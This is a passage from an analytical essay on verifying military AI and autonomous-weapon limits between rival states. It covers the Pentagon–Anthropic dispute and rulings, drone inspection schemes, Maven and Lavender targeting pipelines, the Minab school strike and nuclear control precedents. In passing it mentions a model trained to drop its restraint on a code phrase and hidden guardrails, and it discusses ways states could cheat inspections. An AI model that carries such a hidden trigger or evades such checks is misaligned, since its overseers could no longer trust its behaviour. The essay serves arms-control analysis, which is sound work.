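The Pentagon's central argument is that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how its armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Anthropic is unelected. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, so the disagreement was over whether a company may attach conditions to the products it sells. Some critics of military AI share part of the Pentagon's concern. Khlaaf, for example, found it worrying that private corporations have the power to make wartime decisions that are ultimately the duty of states.

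The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael told Fortune he feared that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during a fight and put soldiers at risk. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In Pirate Wires, he described shooting down a missile from space, where the defender might have 90 seconds. A phone call to a supplier would not work there. But Michael also said Anthropic was open to automation in that case, and Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations.

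The weakness in the Pentagon's case is that the government interprets the law that is supposed to restrain it. The Intercept notes that American governments have claimed all their surveillance programmes, drone strikes and invasions were legal. State B would have the same difficulty if State A promised to use its model only for lawful purposes, because A's lawyers would decide whether an attack on B was lawful self-defence.

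For arms control, though, the Pentagon's position has an advantage. Treaties bind governments, and a treaty that the United States ratifies becomes part of federal law. If such a treaty restricted military AI, a contract for "all lawful purposes" should exclude whatever the treaty prohibited, without any company having to negotiate for it. Other parties to the treaty would still need a way to verify that the United States was complying.

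### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company brought two cases. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

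On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

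Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings that favoured the government. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

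Both cases are about whether the government could punish Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether the red lines were wise, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose other suppliers.

The government's argument about trust still matters for verification. According to Lawfare, the government was concerned that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is the same problem as the hidden code phrase, except that here the customer is worried. The Pentagon had tested each Claude model on its own systems before deployment, as often as it liked, and still argued that the model might contain behaviour the tests had not found.

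The district court was not persuaded, because nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon's tests would miss such behaviour. But if the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, State B has much more reason to fear a model that its rival built and a test that its rival helped arrange.

### How does a supplier differ from a rival state?

A supplier has three advantages over State B as an inspector. It trained the model, so it knows what the model usually refuses. Its staff can hold security clearances and work beside the users. The supplier also wants its government to be able to win wars, so the government risks less by showing it how the military uses AI.

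However, a government also has power over its suppliers. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. State A has no such authority over State B. If B catches A cheating, it can put its forces on alert, build more weapons or leave the treaty. If OpenAI catches the Pentagon cheating, it can end the contract, but the Pentagon can then turn to another company.

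Even a supplier with full access would not solve B's problem, because B could not use what the supplier found. OpenAI's cleared employees would commit a crime if they told a foreign government how the Pentagon uses the company's models in classified operations. If they announced only that everything was in order, B would have to treat that as a statement from the American side, much like a test report from the Pentagon.

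New START's inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads because both governments had agreed to let them. The published parts of the two companies' contracts don't give either company a comparable right to pick a strike and see who approved it.

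## Can inspectors verify a weapon system instead?

Inspectors who cannot check a model once it is on a military network can at least inspect the weapons. Missiles, launch vehicles and large drones are kept at known bases, so State B could count State A's much as the United States counted Soviet silos. The count would also help B judge A's capacity for aggression, because 200 strike plans a day are of little use without the weapons to carry them out.

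Small drones are harder to count. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Satellites cannot count drones in crates, and an inspector's count of a warehouse would be out of date within days.

Even with a perfect count, inspectors could not tell which drones were autonomous, because the same drone can either wait for a pilot's command or attack without one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the conversion could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. They noted that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, since inspectors could see that most had no room for a crew.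 But around 40 countries now own armed drones, and Altmann (2024) concluded in *Verification Is Possible* that these countries will not give them up soon. A treaty would therefore have to permit piloted drones and restrict autonomous ones, although the two can look identical.

### What the hardware shows

An inspector can tell from the outside of a drone whether it is built to carry weapons. Altmann lists the signs, such as bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, the fittings under the wings that hold missiles. Antennas show whether a pilot could control the drone by radio. If it has no communication link at all, it must be autonomous or follow a fixed program. A link doesn't prove that a pilot controls every attack, since the software may continue an attack after the link fails.

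Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors also look inside the weapon for AI chips, processors that run AI software much faster than ordinary ones. If the firing controls have no such chip and no connection to any AI elsewhere, AI probably does not control them. This check is quick and reveals fewer secrets than reading the code would. But he calls it blunt and recommends it mainly as a first pass to find the weapons that need closer study.

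The chip check works best on large drones, which have to process a lot of sensor data quickly. On a small drone, an ordinary processor may be enough. A model in a data centre can also control a drone by radio, without any AI on board. Finding a chip does not prove that a drone is autonomous, because a piloted drone may use one only to navigate.

### Reading the control software

The direct way to verify a weapon system would be to inspect its software. Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Inspection is also difficult because the code is long, it includes machine-learned parts that even engineers cannot interpret, and an autonomous function could be hidden anywhere in it. Many experts have therefore assumed that inspectors must see all of a weapon's software or learn nothing useful.

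Mittelsteadt disagrees, because only a few of a weapon's many subsystems matter. Suppose State A's drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communication and weapon release. A opens the weapon-release subsystem to State B's inspectors as a verification zone and keeps others closed. The inspectors assume AI runs all the closed parts, then trace where weapon release gets its instructions. If a command to fire could come from a closed part, the drone fails the inspection, even if that part contains no AI. To pass, A has to show that the command can come only from a human, through parts the inspectors can read.

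A could make this easier by sending all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that filters them. The checkpoint might let the navigation software supply target coordinates but block any order to fire that did not come from the pilot's console. Inspectors would then have one small program to understand.

Inspectors can use this method to find a hidden path from the drone's AI to its trigger, but they cannot tell whether a pilot or another program is sending commands from the console unless they examine the console too. The method would also be hard to apply to existing drones, whose designers did not separate the subsystems this way. Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce such designs gradually, and he warns that giving a rival access to part of a weapon may make the weapon easier to hack.

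The result can also become outdated as soon as the inspectors leave, because A can load new software. Mittelsteadt suggests keeping a hash of the inspected code, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a model, and comparing the drone's code against it on the next visit. A could restore the old code before that visit, so he also considers a device on the drone that periodically computes and broadcasts the fingerprint. He also suggests a sensor that measures the radiation electronics give off while running code and looks for unusual patterns. He says engineers still have to find out whether these methods are practical.

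Altmann considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. He and Mittelsteadt disagree less than it seems, because Mittelsteadt's method depends on weapons designed for inspection, and armed forces have few of those. A treaty for the next few years would do better to assume that Altmann is right.

### Demonstrations

A could also show B how a drone behaves. Mittelsteadt mentions demonstrations of safety and control as an option but does not develop the idea. In a simple version, B's inspectors would pick a drone at random from one of A's bases. A pilot would send it towards a target, the inspectors would cut the radio link halfway, and everyone would watch what it did.

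If the drone attacked anyway, B would know that this type can attack without a pilot. If it turned back, B would know only how one drone behaved that day with that software. A could have programmed it to attack without a link only after a certain date, or only over B's territory, just as a model can be trained to drop its restraint when its input contains a code phrase. Demonstrations can confirm that a weapon has an ability, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one.

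### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose a five-step scheme for checking attacks after they happen, since nobody can be sure beforehand what a drone will do. Their treaty would require a human to select every target and order every attack, and each state to keep evidence of this.

1. **Record.** The control station saves the video that the pilot saw, a view of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the pilot and the responsible commander.
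2. **Seal.** The station computes a hash of this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the order to attack.
3. **Match.** A second glass box on the drone stores the time at which the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's own data. Right after the attack, the station sends its hash to the drone, whose box stores it as proof that the two were in contact.
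4. **Collect.** An international organisation downloads the hashes during inspections. The state keeps the records.
5. **Check.** Months later, the organisation picks an attack, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the record. It computes the hash again and compares.

Suppose the station's box shows an order at 14:03:10 and the drone's box shows a shot at 14:03:14. If the drone had fired at 14:03:05, the order could not have caused the shot. If A hands over a record with the right hash, the organisation knows that nobody has edited it since the attack. Nobody can learn A's tactics from the hashes, and by the time the organisation asks for the full record, its contents should no longer help A's enemies. Altmann suggests a delay of months, but not much more than a year. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled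 attacks.

Random checks would probably expose a frequent violation. If A carried out 1,000 drone attacks, 50 of them without human approval, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of those 50. But this works only if all 1,000 attacks left a hash, and a drone that A never registered would leave none.

Inspectors would need outside evidence to find such attacks. Altmann suggests witnesses, online material, reactions too fast for a person, and swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. CSIS reports that three to six people typically work on a strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine. At that rate, 100 drones attacking separate targets at once would need 300 to 600 people. If A's control posts had room for only 50, B would have good reason to demand the records.

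A hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that the record was true. If a state filmed an actor at a console while software gave the order, the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study ways of cheating.

A genuine record may also show very little human judgement, such as an officer accepting the software's suggestion after two seconds. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept this as human control, because they want commanders to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Many armed forces that use AI to recognise targets would probably reject such a demanding standard.

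For State B, the biggest weakness is the delay. Nitze's standard requires B to detect a violation in time to respond, and a record that arrives months after a surprise attack is too late. Before the attack, there may be no engagements to check. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore add routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, along with national intelligence. They expect the combination to deter cheating. That seems plausible for a state that cares about its reputation, but less so for one that expects to win a war before inspectors request its records.

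### A type rule for drones

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state could hardly hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons require. If they are right, a treaty could use the type rule that SALT II applied to missile launchers. Once any drone had attacked in a test without human approval, every drone of its type would count as autonomous.

Suppose A and B each agree to own no more than 1,000 autonomous drones. A has 2,500 drones of two types, X and Y. B has seen a type X drone attack without approval in a test, but A has tested the autonomous software for type Y only in simulation. All the numbers are invented.

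| A's drones | Number | Autonomous today | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X, autonomous software | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Type X, piloted software | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Type Y, autonomous software | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 2,500 | 700 | 2,000 |

Under this rule, B needs to see only one test and then count airframes, without finding out which type X drones carry which software. If A converted all 1,800 piloted drones overnight, the count would stay at 2,000, because it already includes them.

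The rule overcounts type X by a factor of ten. A's 700 autonomous drones are within the limit, but A would have to scrap 1,000 drones to comply. It would also have little reason to keep the other type X drones under human control, since they count as autonomous either way. Lowenthal saw the same incentive in the rule for missiles. The drone rule also misses all 500 type Y drones.

A could reduce the overcount by changing the hardware. If it removed the processor that runs the autonomous software from 1,800 type X drones, and inspectors confirmed this, the treaty could count those drones as a separate, piloted type. A's count would fall to 200. Putting the processors back would take longer than a software update. If each drone needed an hour's work, 60 technicians working ten hours a day would need three days. B would gain up to three days' warning if it noticed the work. The method would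 fail for small drones whose ordinary processors can run the autonomous software.

Drone tests are also harder to recognise than missile tests. Radar can show a missile releasing several warheads but cannot show whether a pilot approved a drone's attack. B could listen for a radio link, but some pilots steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal. Suppose B has a 5 percent chance of recognising any one autonomous test. If A flies 30 tests, B has a 79 percent chance of recognising at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). If A does most of its testing in simulation and flies only three, the chance falls to 14 percent.

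The parties would also have to define what counts as a type and what counts as an autonomous attack. Otherwise, A could put its autonomous software in a slightly different airframe, give it a new name and test only that version. The treaty would need physical thresholds like those in START I to distinguish types, and Ukraine alone has some 400 types in use.

Defining autonomy may be even harder. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator "selects" a target only by moving a cursor over it, or whether saying "go" is enough when there is only one target. Experts also use the term inconsistently. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that "autonomous weapons" has no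 settled meaning.

### Why a state's own reviews do not reassure its rival

The United States already applies a strict counting rule to its own weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons much as diplomats do, and it treats any weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous. Unlike the type rule, this classification depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to work, which B cannot observe.

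Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons. Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

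Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings. These reviews mainly concern the law on how states fight, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and do not establish which country the weapon's owner plans to attack.

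The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter in June, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had analysed how the changes might increase the danger to American troops, including from friendly fire. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security.

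The annual reviews make sense for a fast-changing technology, but a rival that relied on the directive would be trusting a rule that the Pentagon can rewrite every year, interpret by itself and waive. The rival also could not see how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how the review process applies to specific weapons.

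Openness would help, but the Department of Defense's reviews are meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its commander did not mean to attack. A drone that reliably carries out a commander's plan for a surprise attack would do well in them. The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly. Quick reprogramming lets engineers correct mistakes, but it also makes B's inspections go out of date.

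B still benefits if A's reviews prevent accidents. If A published a list of the weapons it had reviewed and the modes each one has, B would also have specific claims to check.

### What did the Geneva conference decide?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Lawfare reported. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide the next step.

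The United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

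The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Only after that will the parties decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The experts can now move from discussing elements to writing a text, but a single state can still block the result under the consensus rule.

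Jurist's account of the outcome mentions no decision on verification, and the experts have not yet drafted the substantive provisions. In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verification had played such a small part in the debate, unlike in earlier arms control. This may be because many supporters see the treaty as humanitarian law. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has verification measures.

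A Geneva instrument could set a norm in the same way. But a state gives up little by renouncing blinding lasers, whereas renouncing autonomous weapons could mean giving up the ability to react in fractions of a second against an enemy who waits for human decisions. Altmann expects states to keep such weapons secretly if they fear their rivals are doing so. An instrument without verification would therefore be weakest between well-armed rivals such as A and B.

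### What can weapon checks reveal about aggression?

A lock on the firing circuit would not stop A's government from ordering its pilots to attack, and neither would perfect checks on A's drones. If the government did order an attack, sealed records would prove that A's officers had approved every strike. The records would be evidence both that A had kept its promise about autonomy and that it had attacked deliberately.

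If both sides' drones carried glass boxes, the recorded firing times could help establish who fired first. Suppose side A's boxes recorded a first shot at 04:10 and side B's at 04:52. A could hardly claim that it was responding to a drone attack, but it could still claim that B had started the war with artillery or a cyberattack, which the boxes do not record.

Human control can also limit the size of an attack. At three to six people per strike, 600 operators could carry out 100 to 200 drone strikes at once. With autonomous software, A could launch all 2,000 of its type X drones together. A real requirement for human control would make a large surprise attack harder, at least until A trained more operators or let each one approve a long list of targets. It would also reduce the crisis risk that Altmann fears most, which is that two autonomous forces react to each other faster than anyone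 can stop them.

For early warning, B may learn more from where the drones are than from how they work. If A moved 1,500 large drones to bases within range of B's capital, B would have reason to worry whether people or software were flying them. A limit on the number near the border would restrict both piloted and autonomous attacks, and inspectors could check it without reading any code. But A could give an innocent explanation for the move, such as an exercise or fear of an attack by B, and the drones would look the same whether or not it was true.

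The decision to attack is made outside the drone, and the targets may be chosen outside it too. CSIS argues that lethal decisions are really made in the software that picks targets and directs drones, and wants Directive 3000.09 to treat that software as a weapon in its own right. Under that definition, B's inspectors would have to examine A's command posts as well as its airfields.

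## Can a whole command-and-control pipeline be verified?

After State A's government decides to attack, the orders, target lists and approvals for each strike go through the command-and-control pipeline. A promise about the pipeline therefore comes closest to addressing what State B fears. It also still applies when A changes its equipment. If A promises that a senior officer will approve every strike, the promise covers plans that staff officers write by hand and plans from any model, including a replacement like the one that succeeded Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system.

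Inspectors can copy a model or take a drone apart, but evidence about a pipeline is harder to get because much of a pipeline consists of people's working habits. Inspectors could probably confirm that an approval step exists and that most strikes go through it. They would find it much harder to confirm that the approving officer exercises any judgement.

### How Maven gets from data to a strike

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented pipeline of this kind. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs it from public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike goes through roughly six stages.

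1. **Collecting data.** Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. **Detecting objects.** Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. **Checking the labels.** Human analysts confirm or reject what the models have found.
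4. **Choosing a weapon.** An algorithm ranks the forces that could carry out the strike by time, distance and fuel.
5. **Ordering the strike.** A user picks one of the options and gives the order from the same screen.
6. **Watching the result.** Drones and satellites show what the strike did.

Language models work alongside these stages, answering analysts' questions, looking for patterns in thousands of detections and suggesting courses of action. Accounts differ on how much Claude did in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a tool that scans and summarises documents.

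The gain in speed is less disputed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. After a month, the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

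Maven makes an inspector's job easier in one way. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Inspectors would now have one main system to examine, and it could record each step automatically.

The public material covers what users can do with the software better than it covers who must approve their actions. CSIS describes a user who can order a strike, but doesn't give the user's rank or the number of people who must approve the strike first, which are the facts B would need most.

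The analysts at the third stage had many errors to correct, at least in the past. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, as reported by Air Force Times. At 60 percent accuracy, a careful analyst should have rejected or corrected about four labels in ten, so an analyst who accepted nearly all of them was doing little checking. The software has probably improved since.

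### Twenty seconds per target

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, describe an approval step that was little more than a formality. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

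Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it in targeting. The 20-second and 10 percent figures are allegations from anonymous officers, not official findings. The Guardian also judged the officers' accounts fit to publish, but it relied on the same six people.

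If the officers are right, one of them could approve 1,800 names in a ten-hour shift. About 180 would be mistakes, and checking that each target is a man would not catch those the software had mistaken for militants. State B's inspectors would still find 1,800 human approvals in the records.

Giving officers more time might not be enough. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues cite a decade of research suggesting that people exercise less moral judgement in settings where AI is the authority on what is true. They expect language models to make this worse. An officer with ten minutes per plan may spend them reading the software's own summary of why the plan is sound.

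### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts are lower, but all include more than 100 children.

The evidence that American forces did it is strong. According to Just Security, munitions experts judged the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to be using in the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The same day, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said outdated targeting data may have been the cause.

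The outdated data concerned an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the two sharing a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

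In July, CNN's sources made the more damaging claim that senior commanders had bypassed the database's automatic warnings that some records were years out of date. Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the commanders did so for "expediency". Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which recounts the CNN report, describes these warnings and reports that only a senior officer could put a target on the strike list. All of CNN's sources for these claims are anonymous, and Central Command declined to comment.

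How much AI contributed is still disputed. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list over decades, and he argues that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. Bloomberg reported in September that an internal Pentagon investigation had found excessive trust in AI to be one of the causes, along with old intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости (*Bloomberg*, 2026). In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues treat Maven's processing of the outdated record as the likely cause.

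These accounts may be compatible, since people can create a bad record and software can then speed up its use in a strike. The best-supported claim is that the error began in a record that people had failed to update. The Pentagon's findings would help settle the rest. However, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November.

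If CNN's sources are right, an inspector who checked only for a senior officer's approval would have passed this strike. The inspector would have learned far more from the warnings, which showed that the approving officers had reason to doubt the record and went ahead anyway.

Minab was a mistake within a campaign, but State B fears the campaign itself. Dorsey and colleagues consider the American and Israeli attack on Iran an illegal act of aggression. If they are right, a pipeline in which analysts checked labels and senior officers approved targets was used for aggression without anyone having to break its rules.

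### What could inspectors examine?

Suppose that A agrees to open its pipeline to B's inspectors within limits. They could examine five things.

A gives B a declared map of every step from order to strike, showing the people, software and connections at each. B can then compare the map with what it sees. If B later finds a command post that can order strikes and is not on the map, A has broken the agreement, whatever that post was doing.

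A state that declares a map of its pipeline can leave things out, and it can also be wrong about how the pipeline works. An American official who drew such a map before the war might have included the analyst's digital tool and assumed that its notes reached commanders. The map might also have included target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried out this check before the Minab strike. Inspectors should therefore ask which steps the software enforces and which steps people can skip.

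Inspectors could test the approval step by sitting at the approving officer's desk and trying to send a dummy plan onward without the officer's credentials. If the software blocks the plan, B knows that this version enforces the rule on this path, but not whether the officer reads the plans or whether an aide has the officer's password.

The share of plans that the officer rejects is more revealing. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious error. The chance that 200 plans in a row contain none is less than one in a billion (0.9²⁰⁰), so an officer who approved 200 in a row would almost certainly be missing errors. But once A knew B was watching this number, it could slip in some obviously bad plans for the officer to reject.

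The pipeline's computers can keep a tamper-evident log of every nomination, warning, approval and override. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so A could not change Monday's approval without rewriting every later entry. A sends B the latest hash each evening but keeps the log until B asks for part of it months later, as with the sealed records of drone attacks.

Such a log would have preserved the warnings about Minab and the decision to bypass them. It would not contain an order given by telephone. After a war, B could look for such orders by comparing the log with the damage. If 40 missiles had landed and the log held approvals for 37, three had been launched outside the official pipeline.

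This comes too late to prevent a surprise attack, so B might also ask for an hourly count of approved strikes, which in peacetime should be close to zero. Suppose A's attack needs 300 approvals at three minutes each. One officer would take 15 hours, and B would see the count rise long before the last approval. Ten officers would take 90 minutes, which leaves B very little time. A could also approve the plans months earlier as contingency plans, and the count would look normal on the day of the attack.

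An approval log can show how long each plan was open on the approving officer's screen. Very short times are strong evidence that nobody read the plans, but long times prove little, because an officer can leave a plan open without reading it. If a treaty required three minutes per plan, a state's programmers could meet the requirement by hiding the approval button for three minutes, whether or not the officer read the plan.

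Inspectors could get a rougher figure by counting staff. Before the war, the Pentagon cut Central Command's team of civilian casualty specialists from ten people to one, according to Harici. If that one person had checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, they would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. The real workload was different, since reviewers had looked at many fixed targets in advance. But the calculation gives an upper limit on the average time per target, which A cannot raise by leaving files open.

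Reviewing a target more often does not guarantee a better review, either. The Decoder notes that reviewers looked at the building in Minab several times, but no one updated the database.

**Observed exercises.** Inspectors could watch A's officers work through a simulated crisis in which B has planted errors, such as a ten-year-old target record or a false report that B had attacked. This tests whether people at the approval step notice that something is wrong, which the other checks leave out. If the officers caught all 20 planted errors, B could be 95 percent confident that they would miss no more than about 14 percent of similar ones under similar conditions.

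Rivals have accepted observers at military exercises before. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, European states, the United States and Canada had to invite one another to observe exercises in Europe with 17,000 or more troops. The observers watched for preparations for an invasion and did not test anyone's judgement.

But in an exercise, A's officers would know that B was watching, and political leaders would not be demanding a thousand targets by morning. The Minab target was approved on the first day of a war, when commanders were in a rush, according to CNN's sources. An exercise can also hide preparations for an attack. In early 2022, Russia said that some of the troops it had gathered near Ukraine were taking part in exercises, then invaded.

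Secrecy limits what B can expect to see for all five. Central Command, for example, let only a handful of its own officers read the interviews about Minab, according to Cohen's sources.

### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Nuclear forces offer the strongest precedent for a control that the weapon's user does not hold. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because he worried that a local commander or an ally's troops might use one without authority. The crew that has the weapon does not get the code until higher command sends it with an order to use the weapon.

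The two-person rule adds a second control by keeping anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

State A could copy both controls for its long-range missiles. The approving officer would need a second officer's agreement, and the missiles would need a code from a separate headquarters. Neither a mistaken planning model nor a rogue officer could then start a war alone. This would reassure B about accidents, and A would want the controls for its own sake.

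Neither control restrains the person at the top of the chain of command. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and the officers who receive the order check that it is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise.

A lock can also be installed but not used properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that for years the Air Force had set the missiles' launch code to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code. An inspector who had seen only the lock could not have told whose account was right.

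American officials talked publicly about the locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. They did not ask for inspectors to examine Soviet locks, but relied on Soviet leaders' wish to control their own weapons. Even if State A's leaders had a similar wish, State B could not count on it to keep A from attacking.

Britain did have a veto over the Thor missiles that the United States placed there from 1959 to 1963, because launching them required two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American. If B held a key to A's missiles, A could not use them without B's consent, either for a surprise attack or to defend itself. Britain and the United States could share control because they were allies.

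### What did Biden and Xi agree on nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The commitment concerns who makes the decision, so it applies to the pipeline rather than to any particular model or missile.

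They did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Their wording does not rule out AI that detects an attack, estimates its size and recommends a response, as long as a person then decides. That person may have only minutes to decide and no other source of information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the AI-centred American plan to link sensors and commanders includes integrating nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision while AI shaped most of what the president knew.

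Later steps have broadened the promise but added no verification. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with the United States and Russia voting against it. In November 2026, Trump and Xi pledged in Shenzhen to extend human involvement to every "major" military operation, nuclear or not.

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties checked compliance. At the highest level of oversight, an independent body verifies compliance. At the next level, states report on themselves, and below that they can only raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight at all, and the Lima statement would fall into this group.

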